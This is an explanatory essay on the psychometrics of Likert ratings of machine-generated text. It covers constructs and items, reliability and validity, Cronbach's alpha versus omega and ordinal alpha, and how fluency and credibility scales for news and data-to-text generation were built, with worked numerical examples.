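# Psychometric checks on Likert ratings of machine-generated text

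## Items, scales and what a rating of generated text measures

Natural language generation is the branch of computing concerned with programs that write text. Researchers often compare these programs by asking people to read a sentence and rate how clear or accurate it is on a short ordered scale, then turning the ratings into numbers. The form of these questions, and most of the checks that researchers run on the answers, come from psychometrics, the part of psychology that deals with measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as attitudes and abilities.

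A rater might see a small table of facts about a pub called Wildwood, which serves Indian food, is in the city centre near a restaurant called Raja Indian Cuisine, and is not family friendly. Below the table is a sentence that a program wrote from those facts, such as "Wildwood is a pub in the city centre, near Raja Indian Cuisine, that serves Indian food." The rater completes the phrase "This sentence/short text is..." by marking one of seven points for each of the words clear, coherent, understandable and well-written. The rater then does the same for factual, accurate and complete, which require comparing the sentence with the table. The Wildwood sentence reads smoothly and everything in it is true, but it omits that the pub is not family friendly, so a careful rater could reasonably give it a 7 for accurate and a 4 for complete.

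The sentence is invented, but the table and the questions come from *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets* (van der Lee, Castro Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), which compared three ways of training a program that turns data into text.

Software can also score text quickly and cheaply, and van der Lee and colleagues ran several such measures alongside the ratings. The best known, BLEU, counts exact word matches between the generated text and a reference text. If the reference is "Wildwood is a pub in the city centre that serves Indian food," a sentence that replaces "Indian" with "Italian" matches eleven words out of twelve but gets the cuisine wrong. "For Indian food downtown, try the Wildwood pub" is accurate but matches only five words out of eight. Newer measures such as BertScore use a language model to compare meanings and penalize paraphrase less, and language models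 can now answer the rating questions themselves. Researchers still need human answers to find out how far to trust any of these methods. Some qualities, such as ease of reading, also depend on the reader as much as on the text.

### Constructs, items and judgements

Fluency and correctness are constructs, meaning qualities that researchers want a set of questions to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word for an attribute that a psychologist postulates in people and assumes their test performance reflects. Researchers who evaluate text apply the idea to texts instead of people and call the construct a quality criterion. *HEDS 3.0* (2024), a data sheet for recording how a team ran a human evaluation, includes questions on how the team defined and operationalised each criterion. To operationalise a construct is to decide exactly what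 the rater will see and mark.

The same construct name can cover different qualities in different studies. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, lists correctness and completeness as separate qualities, whereas van der Lee and colleagues treat completeness as part of correctness. A program that makes no mistakes but leaves out half the input table could therefore score well on "correctness" in one study and poorly in another.

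An item is one statement or question together with the fixed set of ordered points on which the rater answers it. Items commonly have five or seven points. *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) describes several forms of item. The points may be numbered, perhaps with words only at the two ends, or each point may have its own verbal label, and some items ask for a comparison. For grammar, van der Lee and colleagues used an item with four described options, from a text that "sounds perfect" to one that is "absolutely out". They numbered the best option 1, then reversed the numbers before the analysis so that a higher number meant better grammar.

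A judgement is the set of answers one rater gives about one text. In this study, each judgement has eight answers: four on fluency, three on correctness and one on grammar.

### From items to a scale

In 1932 the American psychologist Rensis Likert published *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes*, a study of people's attitudes to matters such as internationalism. Likert gave each person a set of statements with five possible answers, from strong approval to strong disapproval, then numbered the answers and added them up. A single answer is a poor guide to an attitude because it also depends on how the respondent reads that statement. Differences in reading raise some answers and lower others, so they partly cancel in the sum. The attitude shifts all the answers in the same direction, so its effect remains.

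A Likert scale, properly speaking, is therefore a set of items on one construct whose ratings are summed or averaged into one score. A rater who marks the Wildwood sentence 6, 7, 7 and 6 on the four seven-point fluency items gives it 26 out of 28, or an average of 6.5. The sum is also finer-grained than a single item, because it can take twenty-five values instead of seven.

Amidei and colleagues argue that items written for a scale should stay together, since each captures one aspect of the phenomenon and can lose its meaning alone. They also want researchers to check internal consistency, which is how strongly the items of a scale vary together and is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. Combining the items can hide differences between them, though. If the Wildwood sentence gets 7 for factual, 7 for accurate and 4 for complete, its mean correctness score is 6, the same as for a sentence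 rated 6 on all three, so the score doesn't show the omission.

Many researchers use only one question for each judgement. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020), which presents another program for turning data into text, crowd workers rated the fluency of texts on a seven-point slider. The instructions defined high fluency as "grammatical, natural, and could have been produced by a skilled native speaker". The paper calls this a Likert scale, a usage that Amidei and colleagues found to be common, but it is a single item, so there are no answers to sum and no internal consistency to check. Raters also have to combine several criteria in one score. A sentence can be grammatical and still sound stilted, and each rater decides alone how much to lower the score for that.

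Four items take a rater four times as long as one, but they do not necessarily provide four separate pieces of information. Van der Lee and colleagues told their raters that "clear" meant the overall message is clear and "understandable" meant the text is easy to understand. A rater who has scored one of these has little left to decide about the other.

### Ordinal and interval scores

Adding up ratings assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified kinds of measurement by what the rules allow. Ordinal scores give only an order. The classic example is the hardness of minerals, which can be ranked by which one scratches which, but the ranking doesn't show how much harder each is than the next. Any renumbering that keeps the order works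 equally well. Interval scores also have equal steps. The rise from 10 to 15 degrees Centigrade is as large as the rise from 20 to 25, and both are 9 degrees in Fahrenheit. The zero point is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

On Stevens's account, a median requires only that the points of a scale be ordered, while a mean requires that they be equally spaced. Suppose three raters using a seven-point scale give one text 4, 4 and 4, and another 2, 2 and 7. The first text has the higher mean, 4 against about 3.7. Renumbering the top point from 7 to 10 preserves the order of the points but raises the second text's mean to about 4.7, above the first's. The medians remain 4 and 2. Researchers have long disputed whether the points of a rating item are equally spaced.

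### Texts, raters and items

Likert's respondents described themselves, so each answer involved a person and a statement. Raters of generated text describe the text, so each answer involves a text, a rater and an item.

Van der Lee and colleagues had 193 raters judge 2,280 texts on seven seven-point items. Each text was judged five times, giving 11,400 judgements and almost 80,000 item ratings. Each rater answered every item but read only 60 of the texts, all from one subject area such as airports or weather reports. Each batch of 60 held twenty texts from each of the three programs. If five severe raters happened to get the same batch, they would therefore lower the scores of all three programs alike, though they could make the airport texts as a group look worse than the restaurant texts.

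With data of this shape, a researcher can ask three questions. The first is whether the items agree, so that a text rated high on "clear" tends to be rated high on "well-written" too. The second is whether the raters agree, that is, whether different people give the same text the same score. The third, which is usually the purpose of the study, is whether the texts differ after averaging over raters and items. A yes to one question does not settle the others, as some invented ratings show.

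| Text | Rater | Clear | Coherent | Understandable | Well-written | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |
| First | B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Second | A | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Second | B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |

The four marks in each row are nearly identical, so the items agree very closely. The raters differ by 3.5 points on both texts. A researcher who looked only at how the items vary together would think this was a good fluency scale, even though both texts have the same average rating of 4.5.

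### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is due to real differences and not to error. Write an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the part that would stay the same if one could repeat the measurement many times over, and E is an error unrelated to T. Then

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X),

a number between 0 and 1. If the scores have a variance of 2, and 1.5 of that comes from T, the reliability is 0.75.

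The formula doesn't specify which differences count as real. In an attitude survey, they are the differences between respondents. In a comparison of texts, they are the differences between texts, and the gap between a generous rater and a severe one is error, or at best a nuisance that a good design can balance out. So the marks in the table are a very reliable measure of how generous raters A and B are, but have no reliability as a measure of the two texts. Anyone who reports that a scale "is reliable" should also say whether it reliably distinguishes raters, texts or something else.

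A score is valid if it measures the construct it is named after, and it can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the raters of the pub sentences get tired of checking the table and start to answer the correctness items by how each sentence sounds. "Wildwood is a family-friendly pub in the city centre that serves Indian food" sounds fine, so everyone gives it 7 for factual, accurate and complete, although the pub in the table is not family friendly. A clumsy sentence with all its facts right gets a 3 on every item from every rater. The scores are consistent across items and raters, they differ between texts, and a second group of equally tired raters would produce the same ones. The scale is reliable, but it measures smoothness instead of correctness. A researcher who trusted it would pick the program that writes the smoothest sentences, even if they were false.

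A researcher could not detect the problem from those ratings alone and would need outside evidence, such as a count of the factual errors in each sentence. Such evidence is hard to get for fluency, because there is no agreed outside standard for it. Cronbach and Meehl wrote about this predicament after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent 1950 to 1954 working out what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity. Construct validity is the one that matters when a test claims to measure something that has no accepted measure.

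Raters can also mix up the two constructs in the other direction. One of the texts in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* contained the words "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which are grammatical but give a politician's name instead of a distance. The researchers suspected that raters still perceive such nonsense as less fluent, in which case a fluency score also depends to an unknown extent on whether the text makes sense.

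## How Cronbach's alpha is computed and what it assumes

Nobody can observe T, the part of a score that would stay the same over repeated measurements, so the reliability, Var(T) / Var(X), can't be calculated directly. One way to estimate it is to measure everything twice. In classical test theory, the set of results that follows from X = T + E, two versions of a questionnaire are parallel if every respondent has the same true score on both and the two sets of scores have the same variance. If the errors on the two versions are also unrelated, the scores share only T, and their correlation equals the reliability.

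Rating each text on two questionnaires requires two good questionnaires and twice the time, and a rater who sees the same text again may remember the first ratings. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) recount in *Part II* that until the 1950s most psychologists therefore split one questionnaire into halves. They correlated the two half-scores and adjusted the result upwards to account for each half being shorter than the full questionnaire. But different splits give different results, and there are three ways to split four items into equal halves and 126 ways to split ten.

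In 1951 Lee Cronbach argued that a single coefficient, which he named alpha, could replace the whole procedure. Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, points out that Cronbach never claimed to have invented it. Kuder and Richardson had published a version for right-or-wrong items in 1937, and Guttman had derived the general version in 1945.

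### From true scores to the formula

Suppose a scale has k items, and X is the sum of a rater's k answers about one text. The variance of X across judgements is the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of items. A covariance measures how much two items vary together, and it is positive if judgements that are high on "clear" tend to be high on "well-written".

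The derivation needs two assumptions. First, the errors on different items are uncorrelated, so any covariance between two items comes from their true parts. Second, the true parts of any two items differ only by a constant. Raters may be less willing to give a 7 for "well-written" than for "clear", but if one text's true score is a point higher than another's on the first item, it must also be a point higher on the second. Psychometricians call such items essentially tau-equivalent, where tau denotes the true score. Every pair of items then has the same covariance, c, which is also the variance of each item's true part.

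The true part of the sum is k times the true part of one item, give or take a constant, so Var(T) = k²c. The covariances inside Var(X) add up to only k(k − 1)c, because an item has no covariance with a second copy of itself. Multiplying them by k/(k − 1) makes up the difference. The covariances are also what remains of Var(X) after subtracting the item variances, so

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / Var(X)).

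A researcher can compute everything on the right from one round of ratings.

If four fluency items each have a variance of 4 and every pair has a covariance of 2, the item variances add up to 16. The six pairs each count twice, so the covariances add up to 24 and the variance of the total score, Var(X), is 40. Alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 16/40) = 0.80, so 32 of the 40 units of variance belong to the true score and 8 to error. The square root of 8, about 2.8, is the typical distance between a rater's total and the average total that the same rater would give over many repetitions. When the four items are averaged on the seven-point scale, that distance is about 0.7 of a point.

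Alpha is negative when the average covariance between items is negative. According to Sijtsma, this sometimes happens because researchers forget to reverse-score a negatively worded item.

The formula counts only the items as a source of error, so it treats all differences between judgements alike, whether they come from the texts or from the raters. The invented ratings by raters A and B in the previous section have an alpha of 0.98, higher than most published questionnaires reach, even though they do not distinguish the two texts. In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) recommend that a researcher first decide what would vary if someone repeated the measurement (the items, the raters, the day) and then choose a coefficient that counts those things as error.

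### The number of items and their mean correlation

Two items with large variances can have a large covariance and still be only loosely related. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of the two items gives a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. If r is the mean correlation between the items, the standardised form of alpha is

standardised alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

In the example every correlation is 2/4 = 0.5, and four items give a standardised alpha of 2/2.5 = 0.80 again. Raw and standardised alpha agree whenever the items have equal variances. If the correlations stay at 0.5 but two items have a standard deviation of 1 and the other two a standard deviation of 2, raw alpha falls to 0.75 while standardised alpha stays at 0.80. Standardised alpha describes a score made by rescaling every item to the same spread before adding. Most researchers who rate texts average the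 marks without rescaling, so raw alpha describes their score. Common statistics programs print both, and *The Relationship Between Unstandardized and Standardized Alpha, True Reliability* warns of the temptation to report the larger.

Solving the formula for r gives the mean correlation behind a published alpha:

r = alpha / (k − (k − 1)·alpha).

An alpha of 0.80 implies a mean correlation between items of 0.50 if the scale has four items, but only 0.17 if it has twenty. Anyone comparing alphas from scales of different lengths should first convert them to mean correlations.

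| Items | Alpha if r = 0.30 | Alpha if r = 0.50 | Alpha if r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The table is an application of a rule that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If a scale has reliability R and someone makes it u times as long with items of the same quality, the new reliability is

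u·R / (1 + (u − 1)·R).

Doubling the four-item scale raises alpha from 0.80 to 0.89, and cutting it to a single item lowers alpha to 0.50. Further gains require increasingly more items, with nine needed to reach 0.90 and nineteen to reach 0.95. These predictions fail if the added items are worse than the old ones, or if tired raters start to answer carelessly.

### The same alpha from two constructs

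Now suppose the four items are "clear", "well-written", "factual" and "accurate". Each still has variance 4. The covariance is 3.6 between "clear" and "well-written" and between "factual" and "accurate", but only 1.2 between any other two items. The covariances add up to 4 × 3.6 + 8 × 1.2 = 24, the same as before, so Var(X) is again 40 and alpha is again 0.80.

These four items measure two things, fluency and correctness. Items in the same pair correlate at 0.90 and items from different pairs at 0.30. After correcting for measurement error, the fluency and correctness scores correlate at 0.33. A fluent sentence full of false statements, rated 7, 7, 1 and 1, gets the same total as a clumsy sentence with every fact right, rated 1, 1, 7 and 7, and this problem does not show up in alpha.

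Split-half coefficients show how this happens. Alpha is the average of all the split-half coefficients, provided that the halves are the same size and the researcher uses a version of the correction that doesn't require them to have equal variances. Putting the two fluency items in one half and the two correctness items in the other gives a coefficient of 0.48. Each of the other two splits puts one fluency item and one correctness item in each half, which makes the halves very similar and gives 0.96. The average of the three coefficients is 0.80. In the single-construct example, all three splits give 0.80.

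Sijtsma built three sets of six items with the same sum of covariances. One set had a single underlying factor, one had two unrelated factors and one had three, yet alpha was 0.533 for all of them. He also built seven tests that each had exactly one factor but had progressively weaker correlations, and alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.20. So a high alpha does not show that a scale measures one thing, nor does a low alpha show that it measures several. Sijtsma and Pfadt explain that alpha depends on the mean of the covariances, while evidence of how many things the items measure depends on how the covariances are distributed around that mean.

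Adding items can raise alpha even when the items measure separate things. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated alpha for hypothetical tests made up of unrelated dimensions. With three dimensions and correlations of 0.30 between the items in each, alpha is 0.28 for six items and 0.64 for eighteen. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* cites these figures as a warning to people who build clinical questionnaires.

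Factor analysis does detect the difference. It looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could produce the observed correlations. A common first step is to compute the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the items' variance each component accounts for, with each item's variance set to 1. The eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the single-construct example, and 2.5, 1.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the two pairs. The first eigenvalue is the same in both, but the larger second eigenvalue for the two pairs shows that those items form two groups. Sijtsma and Pfadt recommend running a factor analysis first and then computing alpha separately for each group of items. In the example, each pair has an alpha of 0.95.

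### When the assumptions fail

If the items measure more than one thing, alpha underestimates reliability. A score is reliable if measuring again would give the same result, whatever the score consists of. Sijtsma and Pfadt illustrate this with the sum of a person's shoe size, intelligence score and blood sugar level. The three barely correlate, so alpha is close to 0, but a second round of measurement would give almost the same total, so the reliability is close to 1.

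For scales with known groups of items, Lee and Harris recommend stratified alpha, which uses ordinary alpha to estimate the error variance within each group and then adds these variances together. In the two-pair example, each pair has a total variance of 15.2 and an error variance of 0.8. The error variances sum to 1.6 and the variance of the total score is 40, so stratified alpha is 1 − 1.6/40 = 0.96. The total score is therefore highly repeatable, although it mixes fluency and correctness.

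Alpha also underestimates reliability if the items reflect the construct unequally. An item's loading is the number of points by which its rating rises when the construct rises by one standard deviation. Suppose "clear", "coherent" and "well-written" each have a loading of 1.9, and a fourth item, perhaps one that raters find confusing, has a loading of 0.3. All four items have a variance of 4. Alpha is then 0.81, and the true reliability is 0.88.

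The coefficient that gives 0.88 is omega, which the psychometrician Roderick McDonald proposed. It starts from a factor model, in which each rating is a constant plus the item's loading times the construct plus an error. Writing λ for a loading and ψ for an error variance,

omega = (sum of λ)² / ((sum of λ)² + sum of ψ).

Here the loadings sum to 6.0, and the square of that sum is 36. The error variances are 0.39 for each of the good items and 3.91 for the poor one, which total 5.08, so omega is 36/(36 + 5.08) = 0.88. Omega equals alpha when all the loadings are equal.

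The difference between alpha and omega is usually small. *On the relationship between coefficient alpha and composite reliability* collected 2,524 pairs of values from published research and found an average of 0.86 for composite reliability, which is some fields' name for a factor-based coefficient like omega, and 0.84 for alpha. With one factor and unrelated errors, the ratio of alpha to omega depends only on the loadings. If three of four items had equal loadings and the fourth didn't reflect the construct at all, alpha would be eight ninths of omega.

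Omega comes in several forms, and a researcher has to choose a factor model before choosing among them. Omega total counts all the variance that two or more items share, while hierarchical omega counts only the variance from the factor that runs through all the items. In the two-pair example, omega total is 0.96 and hierarchical omega is 0.48, so about half of the variance in the total score comes from something common to fluency and correctness. Reporting "omega" without specifying which one is therefore little better than reporting alpha. *Your Coefficient Alpha Is Probably Wrong, but Which Coefficient Omega Is Right?* is a tutorial on choosing the right form.

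Correlated errors are a more serious problem for ratings of text because they can make alpha too high. Raters often answer all the items for a text in a row on one screen, so a rater who has just given "clear" a 6 may automatically give "coherent" a 6 too. A rater in a bad mood may score every item lower. A rater's overall impression of the text can also influence every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect.

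Suppose that in the original example each item's variance of 4 consists of 1 from fluency, 1 from a passing mood that affects all four answers equally, and 2 from errors specific to the item. The covariances are still 2 and alpha is still 0.80. But fluency accounts for only 16 of the 40 units of variance in the total, so the reliability of the total as a measure of fluency is 0.40. Switching to omega doesn't help, because four items with equal covariances fit a one-factor model perfectly and omega is also 0.80.

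If only some of the items share an error, a researcher can add a correlation between those items' errors to the factor model and recompute omega. This requires a good guess about which items those are. In the simulations in *Misestimation of Reliability Using Coefficient Alpha and Structural Equation Modeling*, both alpha and a model-based estimate could be badly off when the loadings were unequal and the errors correlated. Raykov (2004) notes that alpha can be either too low or too high when errors are correlated. It is too low if unequal loadings lower it by more than the shared errors raise it.

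Sijtsma and Pfadt dispute that correlated errors make alpha wrong. In their view, reliability belongs to a particular test given to a particular group under a particular procedure. If a noise disturbs people halfway through, it is part of the procedure, and its systematic effect on the scores is part of the true score T. On this view, alpha still cannot exceed the reliability, though a sample estimate can come out too high by chance.

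The disagreement is about what T contains. If a rater forms the same overall impression each time they read a text, the halo is repeatable and alpha should include it, although the scale then measures something other than fluency. The effect of a bad mood is not repeatable, because the same rater would answer differently on another day. Lee and Harris say that alpha from a single sitting will probably overestimate reliability if the researcher wants conclusions that hold on other occasions. People who evaluate text generators nearly always want such conclusions.

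### Ordinal alpha

Every coefficient so far treats the marks 1 to 7 as equally spaced numbers. Ordinal alpha is meant to avoid this by assuming that each mark reflects an underlying continuous, normally distributed response, which the rater divides into seven ranges. For each pair of items, a program uses the table of how often each pair of marks occurs together to estimate the correlation between the two underlying responses, called the polychoric correlation. The researcher then puts these correlations into the formula for standardised alpha.

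Converting continuous responses into points on a rating scale usually weakens the correlations between items, particularly if the scale has few points or most raters use the same end of it. Ordinal alpha therefore tends to be higher than ordinary alpha. For four items, if the ratings correlate at 0.50 and the underlying continuous responses at 0.60, ordinary alpha is 0.80 and ordinal alpha is 0.86. Supporters of ordinal alpha have used simulations to argue that it is closer to the true reliability when scales have few points and ratings are skewed.

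Chalmers objected in 2018 that ordinal alpha, the higher figure, is the reliability of the sum of the hidden responses, which nobody observes. Researchers have only the marks, without whatever information the slicing lost, and the reliability of the summed marks is what affects their results. *Implementing alternative estimation methods to evaluate the reliability of Likert-scale instruments* gives the same reason for thinking that ordinal alpha may overestimate reliability. The objection seems right for studies that average the marks. Ordinal alpha would suit a study that also estimates the hidden responses and analyses those instead.

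### The dispute over alpha

Sijtsma (2009) argued that a high alpha is not evidence that the items measure the same thing, although researchers take it as such. He also argued that alpha is only a lower bound on reliability, often a poor one, and that better bounds are available. In his example, 828 people who lived near a foul-smelling factory answered an eight-item questionnaire on how they coped with the smell. Alpha was 0.778, while the greatest lower bound, the smallest reliability that the observed covariances allow, was 0.852. Sijtsma argued that there was no good reason to report the smaller number.

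Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, agreed that alpha was unsuitable for judging how well a test measures one concept, but preferred omega total to the greatest lower bound. McNeish (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We’ll Take It From Here*, argued to a broad audience of psychologists that alpha's assumptions are unrealistic for most questionnaires, and that alternatives with less rigid assumptions justify higher estimates. Raykov and Marcoulides (2019) defended alpha. According to Novak and Rebernjak's summary, they hold that alpha has practical value under certain conditions and that researchers should then use it, especially as it often gives similar results to the alternatives.

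A later defence of alpha, *On the importance of coefficient alpha for measurement research*, proves that for one-factor scales the gap between alpha and reliability can be arbitrarily small however unequal the loadings are, so alpha can be trustworthy without equal loadings. But the ratio of alpha to omega depends only on the loadings, so for a given set of unequal loadings the gap vanishes only as reliability approaches zero. For most users, alpha is still close to reliability because good items tend to have similar loadings, which keeps the ratio near 1.

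In simulations that Sijtsma and Pfadt cite, between 78% and 100% of the sample values of the greatest lower bound and a related bound were higher than the true reliability, even with samples as large as 1,000. Sijtsma had recommended the greatest lower bound in 2009 but later urged great restraint in using it. By 2021, he and Pfadt were defending alpha as mild protection against overestimating reliability, because it errs on the low side when a test measures roughly one thing. In *Rejoinder* (2021), they added that the choice of coefficient matters little if the test is soundly constructed.

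*A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* quotes Cronbach's 1951 description of alpha as an estimate of the correlation expected between two tests drawn at random from the same pool of items. For a fluency scale, the pool might contain every adjective raters could sensibly use to describe smooth writing, and alpha would estimate how well a total from four of them correlates with a total from another four. Cronbach later rejected the textbook claim that alpha is a lower bound on reliability. In a 2004 paper, he wrote that he no longer thought the formula was the best way to examine most data, and he favoured estimating the contribution of each source of error separately.

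The choice between alpha and omega matters little for a short scale of similar items, because the two usually differ only in the second decimal place. Neither detects a mood or halo effect that influences every item equally, and neither measures disagreement between raters. Amidei and colleagues list alpha and two versions of omega among the acceptable checks in their advice to researchers who evaluate generated text.

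### The .70 rule and very high values

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.70 as the pass mark and cite Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*, but its 1978 edition gave that figure for the early stages of research, where accepting modest reliability saves time. The first edition, from 1967, had suggested 0.50 or 0.60 for the same purpose. For basic research, Nunnally thought that going much beyond 0.80 was often a waste. For important decisions about individual people, he wanted at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. *The Use of Cronbach’s Alpha* found that authors in science education often cite an arbitrary threshold with little further comment, and that alpha can be acceptable even for scales with recognised problems.

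The Dutch Committee on Tests and Testing, which reviews psychological tests, sets its reliability cut-offs according to how a test will be used. Evers, Lucassen and colleagues (2009) describe the system in *COTAN review system for evaluating test quality*. It rates a test for important decisions about individuals "insufficient" if its reliability is below 0.80. Evers and colleagues concede that the cut-offs rest on the recommendations of prominent scholars, without a decisive scientific argument, and that ratings of values close to a cut-off are hard to defend either way. Sijtsma chaired the committee when it adopted the system.

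A comparison of two text generators averages over many judgements, unlike a decision about an individual, and averaging reduces the error. If the judgements are independent, the number needed for a given precision is proportional to 1 divided by the reliability. At a reliability of 0.80, it takes 125 judgements to match the precision of 100 perfectly reliable ones, and at 0.50 it takes 200. Collecting more ratings can therefore make up for a mediocre alpha, but it cannot make a scale valid. If a scale measures smoothness instead of correctness, more ratings only make the measurement of smoothness more precise.

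A fixed threshold for alpha is also misleading because alpha depends on which texts are rated. Suppose the four-item scale is used first on texts of mixed quality and then on texts that are nearly all good, so that the true variance of each item drops from 2 to 1 while the error variance stays at 2. Alpha falls from 0.80 to 0.67, even though the items are the same and the raters are equally careful. A researcher could raise it again by adding some garbled texts.

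Very high values of alpha are also suspect. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* sets the threshold for concern at 0.90 and attributes such high values to scales whose items are too similar to justify. Alpha rises with the number of items, so thirty items with a mean correlation of only 0.30 have an alpha of 0.93 and need not be redundant. But four items with an alpha of 0.95 have a mean correlation of 0.83, which one might expect from asking the same question four times.

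Suppose a fluency scale consists of "easy to understand", "easy to follow", "clear" and "comprehensible". Raters will give all four nearly the same mark, so alpha will be very high. But the scale will cover only one part of fluency, and a clear but stilted sentence will get full marks. A rater who takes "clear" to mean "short" will probably read the other three in much the same way, so adding up the four marks will not cancel the misreading. Replacing two of the four with "natural" and "grammatical" would probably lower alpha and measure fluency better.

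## How published scales for fluency and correctness were built

Many of the adjectives on scales for machine-written text come from journalism research in which people rated news stories to show what readers care about. Researchers testing news-writing software borrowed these adjectives, and researchers in natural language generation then borrowed from that work. At each step someone dropped, added or regrouped items, so scales with the same name can contain quite different questions.

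### Readers' own words for news

*Exploring receivers' criteria for perception of print and online news* (Sundar, 1999) built its scale from readers' responses, whereas most people who write a questionnaire choose the adjectives themselves. Sundar gave people news articles, asked what they thought of them, and condensed the answers into 21 items. Different people then rated different articles on those items. Factor analysis sorted the items into four groups, which Sundar named credibility, liking, quality and representativeness. Representativeness applies more to a selection of stories, such as a front page, than to a single article.

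A scale built from readers' words is less likely to omit something readers notice, but it covers only the faults in the texts those readers saw. Professionals had written and edited the 1999 news texts, so readers had little reason to offer words for a sentence that breaks off halfway or a politician's name where a runway length should be.

In 2014 Christer Clerwall, of Karlstad University in Sweden, applied adjectives like these to computer-written news. Clerwall gave 46 media and communication students one of two English reports on an American football game, one by a journalist and one by software, without saying who had written it. According to *Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2016), the students rated credibility by whether the report was informative, trustworthy, objective and descriptive, and readability by whether it was pleasant to read,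 clear, well written, coherent and not boring. According to Cision's *Do you know whether this press release was written by a human?*, readers found the journalist's report coherent, well written and pleasant to read, and the software's report descriptive and boring but objective and trustworthy.

The differences were small, and the students could not tell which report came from a computer. But with about 23 readers per report, a study is likely to detect a difference only if it exceeds about 0.8 standard deviations. Clerwall's results therefore suggest which adjectives might be worth testing but can't show that the two reports were equally good.

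Van der Kaa and Krahmer (2014), in *Journalist versus news consumer*, instead took their items from research on why people believe a speaker or an organisation. They showed 232 Dutch speakers, 64 of them journalists, a short computer-written article about a football match or share prices. Half of the versions had a label attributing the article to a journalist. Participants rated the writer and the article on a five-point scale from very low to very high for qualities such as intelligence, authority, honesty and accuracy.

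A factor analysis produced two scales. The expertise scale consisted of expertise, intelligence and authority, and the trustworthiness scale consisted of reliability, honesty, accuracy and being fact-based. Neither scale included education, bias, completeness or text quality. Van der Kaa and Krahmer mention twelve items but list eleven, so another researcher could not reproduce the questionnaire exactly. They also give no alpha for either scale, so another researcher could not compare internal consistency.

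Their participants had no match statistics or share prices to check the article against. They could judge only whether it seemed accurate, so the factor analysis grouped "accuracy" with "honesty". An item called "accurate" measures something else when raters have the data on the same screen.

### From 21 items to three scales

Graefe and colleagues wanted to vary both an article's actual author and the author named on its label. They found no agreed way to measure news quality, so they first ran a small pretest to choose the items.

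Forty people each rated one computer-written article about soccer or finance. They rated it on 21 items, using a seven-point scale from "I completely agree" to "I completely disagree". Seventeen items came from Sundar. The other four, "trustworthy", "complete", "descriptive" and "fact-based", came from Clerwall and from van der Kaa and Krahmer. Participants could suggest more items, but only four did, and their suggestions had nothing in common.

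The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, in which they did not specify any groups in advance. It gave three groups of four items:

- credibility: accurate, trustworthy, fair, reliable
- readability: entertaining, interesting, vivid, well written
- journalistic expertise: coherent, concise, comprehensive, descriptive

Forty people is very few for estimating the 210 correlations among 21 items. With a sample that size, a true correlation of 0.50 can easily come out anywhere between 0.22 and 0.70. A common rule of thumb is ten people per item, which would be 210 people. The pretest also used only two articles, both written by software, so the correlations mostly reflect differences between readers. If one person likes sports reports and another finds them tedious, ratings of "entertaining" and "interesting" will rise and fall together even though the article is the same.

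The names given to groups of items can also mislead. Graefe and colleagues use "readability" for the factor Sundar called "liking". Their readability scale is also mostly about liking, since three of its four items cover whether the article is entertaining, interesting and vivid. Only the fourth, "well written", is close to what people who evaluate text generators mean by fluency. Graefe and colleagues' expertise scale shares no items with van der Kaa and Krahmer's, which covered the writer's intelligence and authority.

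The main study used the twelve remaining items, rated on a five-point scale instead of a seven-point one. The researchers recruited 1,107 people from a German volunteer panel and kept the 986 who finished the questionnaire. Each person read a soccer article and a finance article, one labelled as a journalist's work and the other as an algorithm's. The label was true for some readers and false for others. The soccer article covered a second-division match so that few readers would care strongly about the result.

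Graefe and colleagues concluded that their measures were reliable, based on a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 for credibility, 0.85 for readability and 0.76 for expertise. Readers rated the computer-written articles higher on credibility and expertise and lower on readability. When the articles were correctly labeled, mean readability was 2.9 for the journalists' articles and 2.2 for the software's. Readers rated an article higher on all three scales when its label named a journalist, regardless of who had written it, although most of these differences were small.

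Graefe and colleagues interpret the result as a trade-off for publishers between credibility and readability. Given the items in the readability scale, the result shows that people found the software's articles duller, not that they had trouble following them.

### The soccer reports of PASS

PASS is a program that turns the statistics of a soccer match into two short Dutch reports, one for the fans of each team. It fills gaps in sentences taken from reports on the clubs' websites. Van der Lee, Krahmer and Wubben (2017) asked 20 Dutch students to rate 20 of its reports for clarity and fluency, using two seven-point items for each. The clarity items were "The message of this text is completely clear to me" and "While reading, I immediately understood the text". The fluency items were "This text is written in proper Dutch" and "This text is easily readable".

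These items are full statements, unlike the single adjectives of the news studies, so they leave less room for different readings. But a long sentence full of subordinate clauses may be proper Dutch and still be tiring to read. The researchers pointed out that the average ratings, 5.64 for clarity and 5.36 for fluency, were well above the neutral 4. The students rated no human-written reports, so the neutral point was the only thing to compare these averages with.

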